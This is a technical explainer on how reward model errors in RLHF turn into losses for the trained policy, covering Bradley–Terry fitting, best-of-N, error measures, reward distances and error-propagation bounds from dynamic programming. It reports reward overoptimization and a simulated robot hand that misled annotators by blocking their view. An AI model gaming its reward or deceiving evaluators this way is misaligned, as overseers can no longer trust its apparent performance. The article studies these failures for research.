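# Which reward model errors do most damage to the policy trained on them

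## What is a reward model, and how is its quality measured?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good a person would find the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact or helpfulness. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model replaces human judgement in that last step because a training run generates far more responses than people could read.

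Every reward model makes mistakes, and training a language model for high scores favours the responses that the reward model overrates as well as those that deserve their scores. Some mistakes hardly affect the finished language model, while others badly damage it. Developers usually report a reward model's quality as an average, which gives little information about which kinds of mistake the model makes.

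*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. It credits 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the standard recipe. Early applications were often control problems, and ChatGPT later made the method famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in September 2026) describes RLHF as one part of the training that developers now give a language model after it can predict text. They also teach it by imitation to follow instructions, and they train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Reward models matter most for tasks where a program can't check the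 answer.

### From comparisons to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the preference data used to train reward models. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator picks the first. The dataset records this choice, but not the reason for it or how much better the first response was.

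To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a hidden strength, and a judge picks one response over another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to a score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

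Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. If their scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number in place of the next word. Developers fit it by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the recorded choices:

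loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_chosen) − r̂(x, y_rejected)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores three points lower, so pairs in the wrong order influence the parameters most. Lambert points out that the loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons never determine the absolute level of the scores.

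Here r̂ is the reward model's score and r* is the true reward that the comparisons are supposed to reflect. The reward error, e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y), is positive where the reward model overrates a response.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

In this literature a language model goes by the name of policy, because it acts as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The policy before optimization is the reference policy, π_ref. Most RLHF training aims to raise the average score without moving too far from it:

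maximize E[r̂(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and β sets the price per unit of it. Zeng and colleagues write out the exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often. If one outscores the other by β, the optimized policy produces it about 2.7 times as often; if it outscores the other by 5β, about 148 times as often. The price β therefore decides how large a scoring mistake has to be before it changes what the model writes.

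Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution by policy gradient training. They sample responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the parameters along

the average of A(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where A(x,y) is the score minus some baseline. Responses that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so. Then the cycle starts again with samples from the changed policy. The usual variants are PPO, which limits the size of each step and estimates the baseline with a second network; RLOO, whose baseline is the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt; and GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. The differences can matter in practice: in *Back to Basics* (2024), the plainest form of policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

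Best-of-N needs no training at all. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score:

ŷ = the yᵢ among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r̂(x, yᵢ).

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the procedure behaves like a new policy, whose distance from the reference policy is KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. A thousand draws give a KL divergence of about 6 nats and sixty thousand give about 10, so each further increase takes many more draws than the last. Policy gradient training isn't constrained in this way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

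The choice between best-of-N and policy gradient training affects which reward model errors a policy encounters. Best-of-N can only return outputs that the reference policy already writes occasionally, while policy gradient training can make extremely rare outputs common. With enough optimization, either method can lead to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

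### Accuracy, squared error and regret

Accuracy is the measure that most benchmarks report. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt x and a chosen distribution D of response pairs:

accuracy = the probability, over pairs drawn from D, that r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′) has the same sign as r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′).

Pairwise accuracy is easy to compute because it requires only ranked responses, not numerical true rewards, but it ignores how much better one response is than another. For example, three responses might have true rewards of 10, 2 and 1. A reward model that swaps the first two ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but choosing its top-ranked response loses 8 points. A reward model that swaps the last two has the same accuracy, and its top-ranked response is the best one. If the true rewards were 10, 9.9 and 1, the first swap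 would lose only 0.1 points, and accuracy would still be two thirds. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly cautions that high accuracy is a prerequisite for strong RLHF training but does not guarantee it.

Theorists more often work with mean squared error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Huang, Block and colleagues, it is an average over responses from the reference policy:

ε²(x) = E under π_ref of (r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y))².

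Squared error weights mistakes by size, so a mistake of ten points counts a hundred times as much as a mistake of one. But it ignores the sign, so overrating a bad response counts the same as underrating a good one by the same amount. It also depends on the units of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not best-of-N's choices. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error.

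Their objection is right for best-of-N but weaker for training with a KL penalty. There the scale of the scores matters, because multiplying them by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten. The arbitrary level of the scores is a problem in both cases, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the squared error but affects neither method. Squared error is informative only after someone has fixed the level and scale of the scores.

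Sriraman and Block also doubt whether a numerical true reward exists when the only evidence for it is a set of pairwise choices. They prefer to judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against another policy's responses. The doubt is fair, but by their own analysis, a low error on pairs cannot guarantee that a policy loses little expected true reward. Judging how bad the bad responses are still requires some measure of how much better one response is than another.

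Accuracy and squared error are also limited because both are averages over a particular sample of responses. If the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million attempts, a huge error on it barely changes either average. Razin and colleagues note that benchmark pairs often come from sources other than the model being trained, while during RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. A good benchmark average may then describe responses that the policy no longer produces. Huang and colleagues concede that their squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward error, and use it mainly because it is commonly used.

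Regret measures the outcome. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy's responses. The regret of an optimized policy π̂ against a better comparator policy π* is

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

The other two measures should predict how well the trained policy performs. Measuring that performance directly also has limits. The result depends on what the policy is compared against, and choosing between reward models this way requires training a policy on each one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) adds that testing the finished policy cannot show whether a fault came from the reward model or from the optimization.

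For their own experiments, Wen and colleagues define a regret that runs from 0 for the best policy within a fixed KL distance of the starting model to 1 for the worst. Nobody can find those two policies, so they instead train one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward with identical settings, then divide the first policy's gain in true reward by the second's. A value of 0.6 means that the first policy gained 60% as much true reward as the second, and a negative value means that training on the reward model made the policy worse than the starting model.

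### A second reward model in place of the truth

Calculating squared error or regret requires r*, the true reward, which nobody can look up. Researchers could in principle estimate it by asking people, but Gao and colleagues found this too expensive because estimating preferences accurately takes many labels, the effects are often small, and tracing a curve requires many measurements. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

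Most experiments on reward errors follow this design. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They test on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, which requires more than a million gold scores, too many to collect from human annotators. They can also choose to add human-like inconsistency to the labels. When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% differed from the labels that the gold scores alone would give.

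Wen and colleagues get 90 gold–proxy pairs from only ten reward models. They train the models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of its labels flipped at random, and use each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Because the flips are random, however, the design mostly varies how much noise is in the training data. There is less variety in the kinds of mistakes the reward models make, though that is what one would most like to vary.

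The main weakness of this approach is that the gold model has flaws of its own, which the proxy may share. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models may correlate substantially with one another, and their gold and proxy models both used the GPT-3 architecture. If both models overrate long answers, for example, a policy that pads its answers will score higher on both, and the padding will look like an improvement even though a human reader would consider it a fault.

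Human labels would not fully remove the difficulty. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that moved into the annotators' line of sight without ever reaching the object it was meant to grasp, because the annotators could not tell the difference on a flat image. They also cite a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. There is no reason to expect a gold model to reproduce failures like these. Gold–proxy experiments are therefore good evidence of how a gap between two scoring functions makes a policy worse, but much weaker evidence of which gaps exist between real reward models and the people whose preferences they model. Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

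Within those limits, the design makes it possible to compare reward models that have the same quality score but make different errors. For example, one reward model might be off by one point on every response, up or down at random, while another is exact on 99 responses out of 100 and overrates the remaining one by ten points. Both have a mean squared error of 1, and the comparison tests whether policies trained on the two models turn out differently.

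## How does an error in the reward become a loss for the policy?

Two reward models with the same mean squared error can produce very different policies, because the damage depends on which responses the reward models score incorrectly.

Take a single prompt and write E_π[·] for an average over responses drawn from the policy π. Let π* be the comparator policy, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest average score in some set of policies that also contains π*. The true reward is the score minus the error, r* = r̂ − e, so

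regret = E_π*[r*] − E_π̂[r*]

= E_π*[r̂ − e] − E_π̂[r̂ − e]

= (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]

≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e].

The last step can drop the bracket because π̂ has the highest average score in the set, which makes the bracket zero or negative.

The term E_π̂[e] is the average amount by which the reward model overrates what the new policy writes. The term E_π*[e] is the same average for what a good policy would write. It is subtracted, so underrating good responses raises the bound just as overrating bad ones does. Equal average errors cancel, so if a reward model overrates politeness by five points and both policies are always polite, that error adds nothing to the bound. The bound also equals the sum over responses of (π̂(y) − π*(y)) · e(y), so an error on a response that both policies write equally often drops out, however large it is.

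The bound does not include the reference policy, but developers usually measure the reward model's error on that policy's responses. Applying this measurement to a different set of responses requires an assumption about coverage, which a later section discusses.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the corresponding result for multi-step problems where the learner has only a fixed dataset. They call the error on the learned policy "spurious correlation" and the error on the optimal policy "intrinsic uncertainty". Of the two policies, only the learned one depends on the reward model's mistakes, because optimization selects for high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a separate coin toss for each adds one point to its score or subtracts one. The average error on either response is zero, but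 the average error on whichever scores higher is +0.5. Jin and colleagues show that a learner can remove the spurious correlation by marking down options the dataset covers poorly, but that no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty.

If π̂ maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty, the same inequality holds when regret is defined using true reward minus that penalty.

### Three reward models with equal squared error

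Suppose the reference policy can produce only three responses to a prompt. It produces y₁ 90% of the time, y₂ 9% and y₃ 1%, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0. Reward model A badly overrates y₃ and is otherwise exact. Reward model B adds 0.1 to every true reward. Reward model C slightly overrates y₁ and underrates y₂.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of y₁ (true reward 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
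| Score of y₂ (true reward 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Score of y₃ (true reward 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy on distinct pairs | 89% | 100% | 11% |
| Top-ranked response | y₃ | y₂ | y₁ |
| Bound from the inequality | 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Regret of the top-ranked response | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

The three models have the same squared error. Accuracy is more misleading, because it is far higher for A than for C even though A's top choice is more harmful. Two different responses drawn from the reference policy are y₁ and y₂ about 89% of the time, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how a model ranks that pair. Model A ranks it correctly and misranks only the rare pairs that include y₃, but y₃ is the response it ranks highest.

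The bound puts the models in the right order. It exceeds the regret by 0.2 for A and by 0.05 for C. Each gap equals the term that the derivation dropped, which is how much higher the model scores its top choice than y₂.

A policy fully optimized against C always produces y₁, which the reference policy already produced nine times out of ten. Its average true reward falls only from 0.522 to 0.5, so the training is mostly wasted. Training against A is more harmful because it reduces a tolerable policy's true reward to zero. In experiments with real reward models, Wen and colleagues likewise found that policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could have quite different regret.

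### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

Model B's error is an offset, the same amount added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Offsets can differ between prompts without doing harm. The policy does not affect which prompts it receives, and its response probabilities for each prompt sum to one, so the offset contributes equally to both terms of the bound. In training with a KL penalty, the normalizing constant Z(x) cancels the offset, and the group averages that RLOO and GRPO subtract remove it before the parameter update.

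An evaluator can remove it too, by subtracting the average error for each prompt before squaring. This centred squared error is zero for model B but still about 0.01 for both A and C. Centring therefore removes B's harmless error but doesn't help distinguish A from C.

Offsets can still do harm earlier, while developers are fitting the reward model. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies training on numerical ratings, such as scores out of ten. A developer can fit the ratings directly (pointwise learning) or fit the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt (pairwise learning). The paper assumes that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which the model may be unable to represent.

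Suppose there are n prompts with k rated responses each, and the learner picks from M candidate reward functions. Leaving out constant factors on the statistical terms, their bounds on centred squared error, each of which holds with probability 1 − δ, are

pointwise: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/n + σ²/(nk)] · log(M/δ)

pairwise: [F²/n + (σ² + F·R)/(nk)] · log(M/δ).

Here F is the largest value any candidate takes, R is the largest rating, σ² is the noise in the ratings, and ε is the squared error of the best candidate. The offsets alone can make ε large, and more data does not shrink it. The pairwise bound has no such term because the offsets cancel in every difference. The rating scale R also has less effect on that bound, because its term shrinks with the total number of ratings and not just with the number of prompts.

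An upper bound does not prove that pointwise learning actually fails, so Lee and colleagues construct a case where it does. Put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 16. There are two equally common prompts, and response a beats response b by two points on both:

| | Rating of a | Rating of b | How often the data contains a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 14 | 12 | 25% |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 0 | 75% |

Prompt 1 has an offset of 12, and most of its data is about response b. Averaged over the dataset, a therefore earns 5 and b earns 9, although a is better on every prompt. The learner must choose between two functions that ignore the prompt. One gives a 2 points and b 0, which is the correct difference, and the other gives a 5 and b 9, which is backwards. The backwards function has a squared error of 27 and the correct one has 72, so pointwise learning selects the backwards function and loses two points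 on every prompt. With 100 sampled prompts, the probability of this mistake is above 99.9%. Pairwise learning finds the correct function, with zero regret, as soon as one sampled prompt comes with both responses.

The construction relies on candidates that cannot represent the offset. A large neural network that reads the prompt might learn it, so the example does not show that pointwise reward models fail in general. Lee and colleagues also find that, for linear reward models, taking differences removes the bias from offsets but can increase the variance, especially when the data seldom contains both a good and a bad response to the same prompt. In their simulations without offsets, pointwise learning had lower regret in every run where such pairs occurred. It lost that advantage as the offsets grew.

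Lee and colleagues then fitted linear scorers to the internal representations of a small Llama model, using 800 training prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, pairwise learning had lower average regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few developers collect 512 ratings per prompt from people, so the gain is more relevant where a program or another model supplies the ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss already works on differences, but Lee and colleagues analyse squared differences and leave the logistic version open.

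Multiplying every score by the same positive number is another error that cannot change which policy has the highest average score. With a KL penalty, though, a larger scale has the same effect as a smaller β. At β = 0.5, the optimal penalized policy for model A has an average true reward of 0.533, compared with 0.523 for model C and 0.522 for the reference policy. Multiplying both models' scores by five lowers the average to 0.452 for A and 0.517 for C. A now produces the worse policy of the two, even though neither model's ranking of responses has changed.

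Problems with many steps allow a further harmless error, called potential shaping. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and a halfway point has a potential of ten, while the start and finish have zero. An agent gains ten points on arriving at the halfway point and loses ten on leaving. The reward is off by ten on both steps, and the total is exactly right. More generally the intermediate potentials cancel along any path, and as long as the final one is zero or discounted away, only −Φ(start) remains. Shaping therefore amounts to an offset that depends on the starting state, just as model B's error depends only on the prompt.

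In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may make a worse policy optimal. For instance, a bonus for reaching the halfway point, with no penalty for leaving it, can make it optimal to walk in and out forever.

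### Distances that discount harmless errors

Since squared error counts offsets, scale and shaping as mistakes, several researchers have designed measures that remove them first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two stages. For each reward function R, an evaluator computes

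C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Shaping changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so two rewards that differ only by shaping come out identical. The evaluator then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, which is unaffected by scale and constants, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

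With a single prompt and a single step, EPIC depends only on the correlation between scores and true rewards. If the responses come from the reference policy, the distances from the true reward are 0.50 for A, 0 for B and 0.60 for C. This correctly gives B no penalty, but still wrongly puts A closer than C. If the three responses count equally, the distances are 0.87, 0 and 0.23, which is the right order. The order changes because y₃ goes from 1% of the weight to a third.

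Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to make their own distance measure fail. In a simulated maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal, they built a reward called Mirage. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so on data collected that way, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preference comparisons. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while those trained on the learned reward scored −5.57, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. When the data mixed random and expert behaviour, some of it came from near the spot, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

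Mirage is a maze version of model A, and Gleave and colleagues conclude from it that a black-box test is predictive only for the situations it covers. They recommend covering a broad range of plausible situations. This is harder for language than for a maze, because nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, and a test that weighted them all equally would consist almost entirely of gibberish. Broad sampling can also backfire. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first stage evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

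In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) treat two rewards as equivalent exactly when they put all policies in the same order, so sharing a best policy is not enough. Gleave and colleagues show why this matters with an example. If a user prefers A to B to C and the model learns A, then C, then B, the agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it picks the worst option. Skalse and colleagues use an earlier proof that only three changes to a reward preserve the order of policies: shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's expected reward.

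A STARC distance removes shaping and the shifts between outcomes, divides by the size of what remains, and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such distance d there are positive constants L and U with

L · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · d.

Regret here is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The worst case covers every switch from one policy to another that scores at least as well under the learned reward. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its regret bound scales with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when policies differ very little in what they achieve. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

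This is about as good as a single number can get for the worst case, but the worst case may be the wrong thing to measure for a language model, because it includes policies that no training run would reach. One absurd string with an enormous score puts a reward model far from the true reward, even if the policy never produces it. The constants L and U also depend on the environment, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. STARC is therefore more convincing as an account of which differences between rewards matter than as a test to run on a reward model with billions of parameters.

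### Where the inequality stops

The derivation assumed that π̂ reaches the highest average score available, but real training usually stops short of it. If π̂ scores up to η less than π*, the bound becomes E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e] + η. Jin and colleagues include a separate term for this shortfall, which they call optimization error. η measures only the size of the shortfall, not its cause or which responses the policy settled on.

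The inequality does not count potential shaping as an error, yet Ng, Harada and Russell report that well-chosen shaping can substantially reduce learning time. Two rewards with the same best policy can thus produce different policies after the same amount of training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the effect of a reward error depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the error itself, and that some errors help under policy gradient training.

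## What did the theory of approximate dynamic programming find about where errors do damage?

Approximate dynamic programming studies problems that require many choices in a row and are too large to solve exactly. A robot or a game-playing program makes thousands of choices, whereas a language model that answers one prompt makes a single scored choice. In a long sequence, an early choice can lead to situations that the training data hardly covers. The field's main finding about errors is that a small average error guarantees a good policy only if the training data covers the situations that certain policies lead to. Much of the later work is about which policies those are.

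### Values, and how errors get into them

A Markov decision process describes a problem with many steps. At each step an agent is in some state s, picks an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, one point per step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points.

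The value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows policy π, and V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves there. Value iteration finds V* by repeating one update, the Bellman operator T:

(TV)(s) = the largest, over actions a, of E[r(s,a) + γV(s′)].

Each update looks one step ahead and uses the current V to estimate everything after that. A policy is greedy with respect to V if it always picks the action with the largest value in this formula. Policy iteration, a related method, estimates the value of the current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to that estimate, and repeats.

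When there are too many states for a table, programmers sample some of them and fit V by regression. Each round of value iteration then produces V_{k+1} = TV_k + ε_k, where ε_k is the fitting error. The next round starts from V_{k+1}, so the error carries into it.

### The bound for the largest error

Suppose no error at any state in any round is larger than ε. In the long run, the greedy policy loses at most

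2γε/(1 − γ)²

from any starting state. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a short proof with two stages. Each round shrinks the old errors by a factor of γ and adds at most ε, so the estimated values end up within ε/(1 − γ) of V*. A greedy policy may then prefer an overrated next state to an underrated one and repeat the mistake at every step, which multiplies the error in the values by up to 2γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the two multipliers are 100 and 198, so errors of one point per round could cost 19,800 points.

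*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that value iteration can lose this much. Its example amounts to a long staircase. On every stair, the agent can step down without penalty or take a penalty to stay where it is. Stepping down is therefore always right, and on high stairs the penalty for staying is almost 198 points per step. In each round, the regression underrates one stair by a point and overrates the stair above it by a point, and in the next round the same two errors occur one stair higher.

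The estimated value of each stair depends on the estimate for the stair below, so old errors pass upwards and add to new ones. Eventually the lower stair of the pair has an estimated value of about −100 and the upper one about +100. By these estimates, stepping down from the upper stair is worth 0.99 × (−100) = −99, and staying there is worth the same, −198 + 0.99 × 100 = −99. The greedy policy may break this tie by staying, and staying forever loses 198/0.01 = 19,800 points.

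The loss is this large only because the agent repeats the last policy at every step. Scherrer and Lesner prove that running the policies of successive rounds from newest to oldest, one per step, reduces the bound to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198 points. On the staircase, each round's policy stays put on a different stair, so an agent that switches policies wastes one step and then moves on.

A developer would have trouble noticing the problem on the staircase. Regression minimizes the average error over sampled states, and most regression methods don't control the largest error. If there are a million stairs and the data covers them equally, two errors of one point make a mean absolute error of two millionths of a point.

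### Average error times a constant

*Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) replaced the largest error in the bounds for policy iteration with a quadratic average of the errors. Munos's 2007 paper covers value iteration. These bounds need an extra constant, which measures how far the states the agent later visits can depart from the training data.

Let μ be the distribution of starting states and ν the distribution of training states. Write P_π for the transition probabilities under policy π, so that μP_π₁P_π₂…P_πᵢ is the distribution of states after i steps under the policies π₁ to πᵢ. Then c(i) is the smallest number for which

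μP_π₁P_π₂…P_πᵢ ≤ c(i)ν

holds at every state, whatever the policies. If c(3) is 5, no choice of policies can make any state more than five times as common after three steps as it is in the training data.

Munos combines these numbers into one concentrability coefficient:

C₂ = (1 − γ)² · Σ i·γ^(i−1)·c(i), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights add up to one. Each contains a factor of i because an error made j rounds before the end affects states j steps away, the final policy can then run for any number of further steps, and there are i ways to split i steps between these two stages. At γ = 0.99 the weighted average horizon is about 199 steps, so the constant depends on where policies could take the agent in the distant future.

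If the mean absolute error over ν is at most ε in every round, then in the long run

average loss over μ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · C₂ · ε.

For root-mean-square errors and losses, √C₂ takes the place of C₂.

On the staircase this bound is fairly tight. If the agent starts on a random stair, agents from at most i + 1 neighbouring stairs can end up on the same stair after i steps, so c(i) = i + 1 and C₂ is 200. The bound is 7.9 points and the actual average loss is about 2. If the agent always starts on the stair where it gets stuck, C₂ is a million, the bound is 39,600 points and the actual loss is 19,800. The errors are the same in both cases, but the loss is about 10,000 times larger in the second because of where the agent starts.

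C₂ is large when policies can concentrate the agent in states that the data rarely covers. Munos gives two extreme cases with N states and uniform distributions. If some policy moves the agent from every state to the same next state, C₂ equals N. If every policy permutes the states, so that each has exactly one predecessor, C₂ is 1, even though the transitions are deterministic. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) stresses that such coefficients depend on the problem's dynamics. Collecting more data from the same distribution therefore leaves C₂ unchanged.

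A bound with a finite constant can still be too loose to be useful. Munos illustrates his result with a walk along N states that gives a reward of one point per step at either end. The largest fitting error is 0.5 for any N, while the mean error is only 2/N. C₂ has an upper limit that does not depend on N and is about 180 at γ = 0.99. With that limit, the bound falls below 100 points, the most that any policy could lose, only when the walk has more than about 70,000 states. Yet the greedy policy can be optimal in the same example, so the theory is a better guide to what makes errors dangerous than to the size of the loss.

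### Typical ratios and recent errors

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, found three ways in which the earlier bounds were too pessimistic. Since c(i) is a maximum over states, a single rare state can make it enormous. Their version uses an average over the training data:

√(E under ν of [(future probability of s / ν(s))²]).

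A state with a huge ratio now matters less if it is very rare in the data. When all policies in an N-state problem drift towards one state and the data is uniform, the maximum ratio approaches N and the new quantity approaches √N. With a million states, the multiplier on the root-mean-square error falls from the order of 1,000 to the order of 32. A coverage coefficient for whole responses also takes the form of an average squared ratio.

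The second change is that later errors get more weight. After K rounds, the error of round k has a weight proportional to γ^(K−k−1). At γ = 0.99, an error made 100 rounds before the last one has about 37% of its weight, and an error made 500 rounds before has less than 1%. A developer should therefore use more data in later rounds. Farahmand and colleagues tried this on a chain of 100 states, drawing fresh samples every 20 rounds. Increasing the sample size over time gave a clearly lower error than keeping it constant, although the constant schedule used slightly more data in total.

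Farahmand and colleagues also narrowed the set of policy sequences that the constant has to cover. The definition of c(i) allows a different worst-case sequence for every i. Their constant for value iteration involves only the optimal policy and one arbitrary policy, which must be the same at every horizon. The ratio of the old constant to the new one can be arbitrarily large. They concede that both constants are difficult to compute for a general problem.

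Which future states matter also depends on the algorithm. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) analyses a method that groups states together, in which errors propagate through the transitions of the grouped model. The usual constants do not fit this analysis because they describe the transitions of the real problem.

### Why the optimal policy's states matter most

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) ranks the constants in the bounds of several algorithms. One constant is better than another if it is finite whenever the other is, and sometimes finite when the other is infinite.

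A corridor with numbered doors shows the difference. The agent starts at door 0, with discount factor γ = 0.99. At each door it can walk to the next door and earn one point, or enter a side room where it earns nothing and can't leave. Walking forever is optimal and earns a discounted total of 100 points. Suppose the training data matches the optimal policy's discounted visits, so that door i has probability ν(i) = 0.01 × 0.99^i and the side room never appears.

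| Constant | Futures that it compares with the data | Value in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| C₂ | any sequence of policies, with more weight on distant steps | infinite |
| C₁ = (1 − γ) Σ γ^i c(i) | any sequence of policies | infinite |
| C₁* = (1 − γ) Σ γ^i c*(i) | the optimal policy, one step at a time | infinite |
| C* | the optimal policy, all steps averaged together | 1 |

C₂ and C₁ are infinite because some policy enters the side room, where ν is zero. C₁* uses c*(i), the version of c(i) for the optimal policy alone. After i steps that policy is certainly at door i, so c*(i) = 1/(0.01 × 0.99^i). Every term of the sum for C₁* then equals 1, and there are infinitely many terms, so C₁* is infinite too.

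C* is defined by averaging the optimal policy's state distribution over time and then comparing that average with ν. Let d*(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^i · P(the optimal policy is in s after i steps), the share of discounted time the optimal policy spends in s. C* is the smallest number for which d*(s) ≤ C* ν(s) at every state s. In the corridor, d* and ν are the same, so C* is 1.

The infinite constants reflect a real danger here. Suppose the regression extrapolates a value of 110 to the side room in every round. Entering from any door then seems to be worth 0.99 × 110 = 108.9, more than walking on. If the regression fits 108.9 at every door, its only error is 1.1 points per round in the side room, outside the training data, yet the greedy policy enters that room and loses all 100 points.

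C* is the best of the four because it does not require ν to cover states that only bad policies visit. Someone who knows roughly which states a good policy visits can also make C* small. In *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Scherrer points out that some ν always makes C* equal to 1. He contrasts this with a problem where one state has infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No ν can give all those states a probability above some fixed minimum, so c(1) is infinite for every ν.

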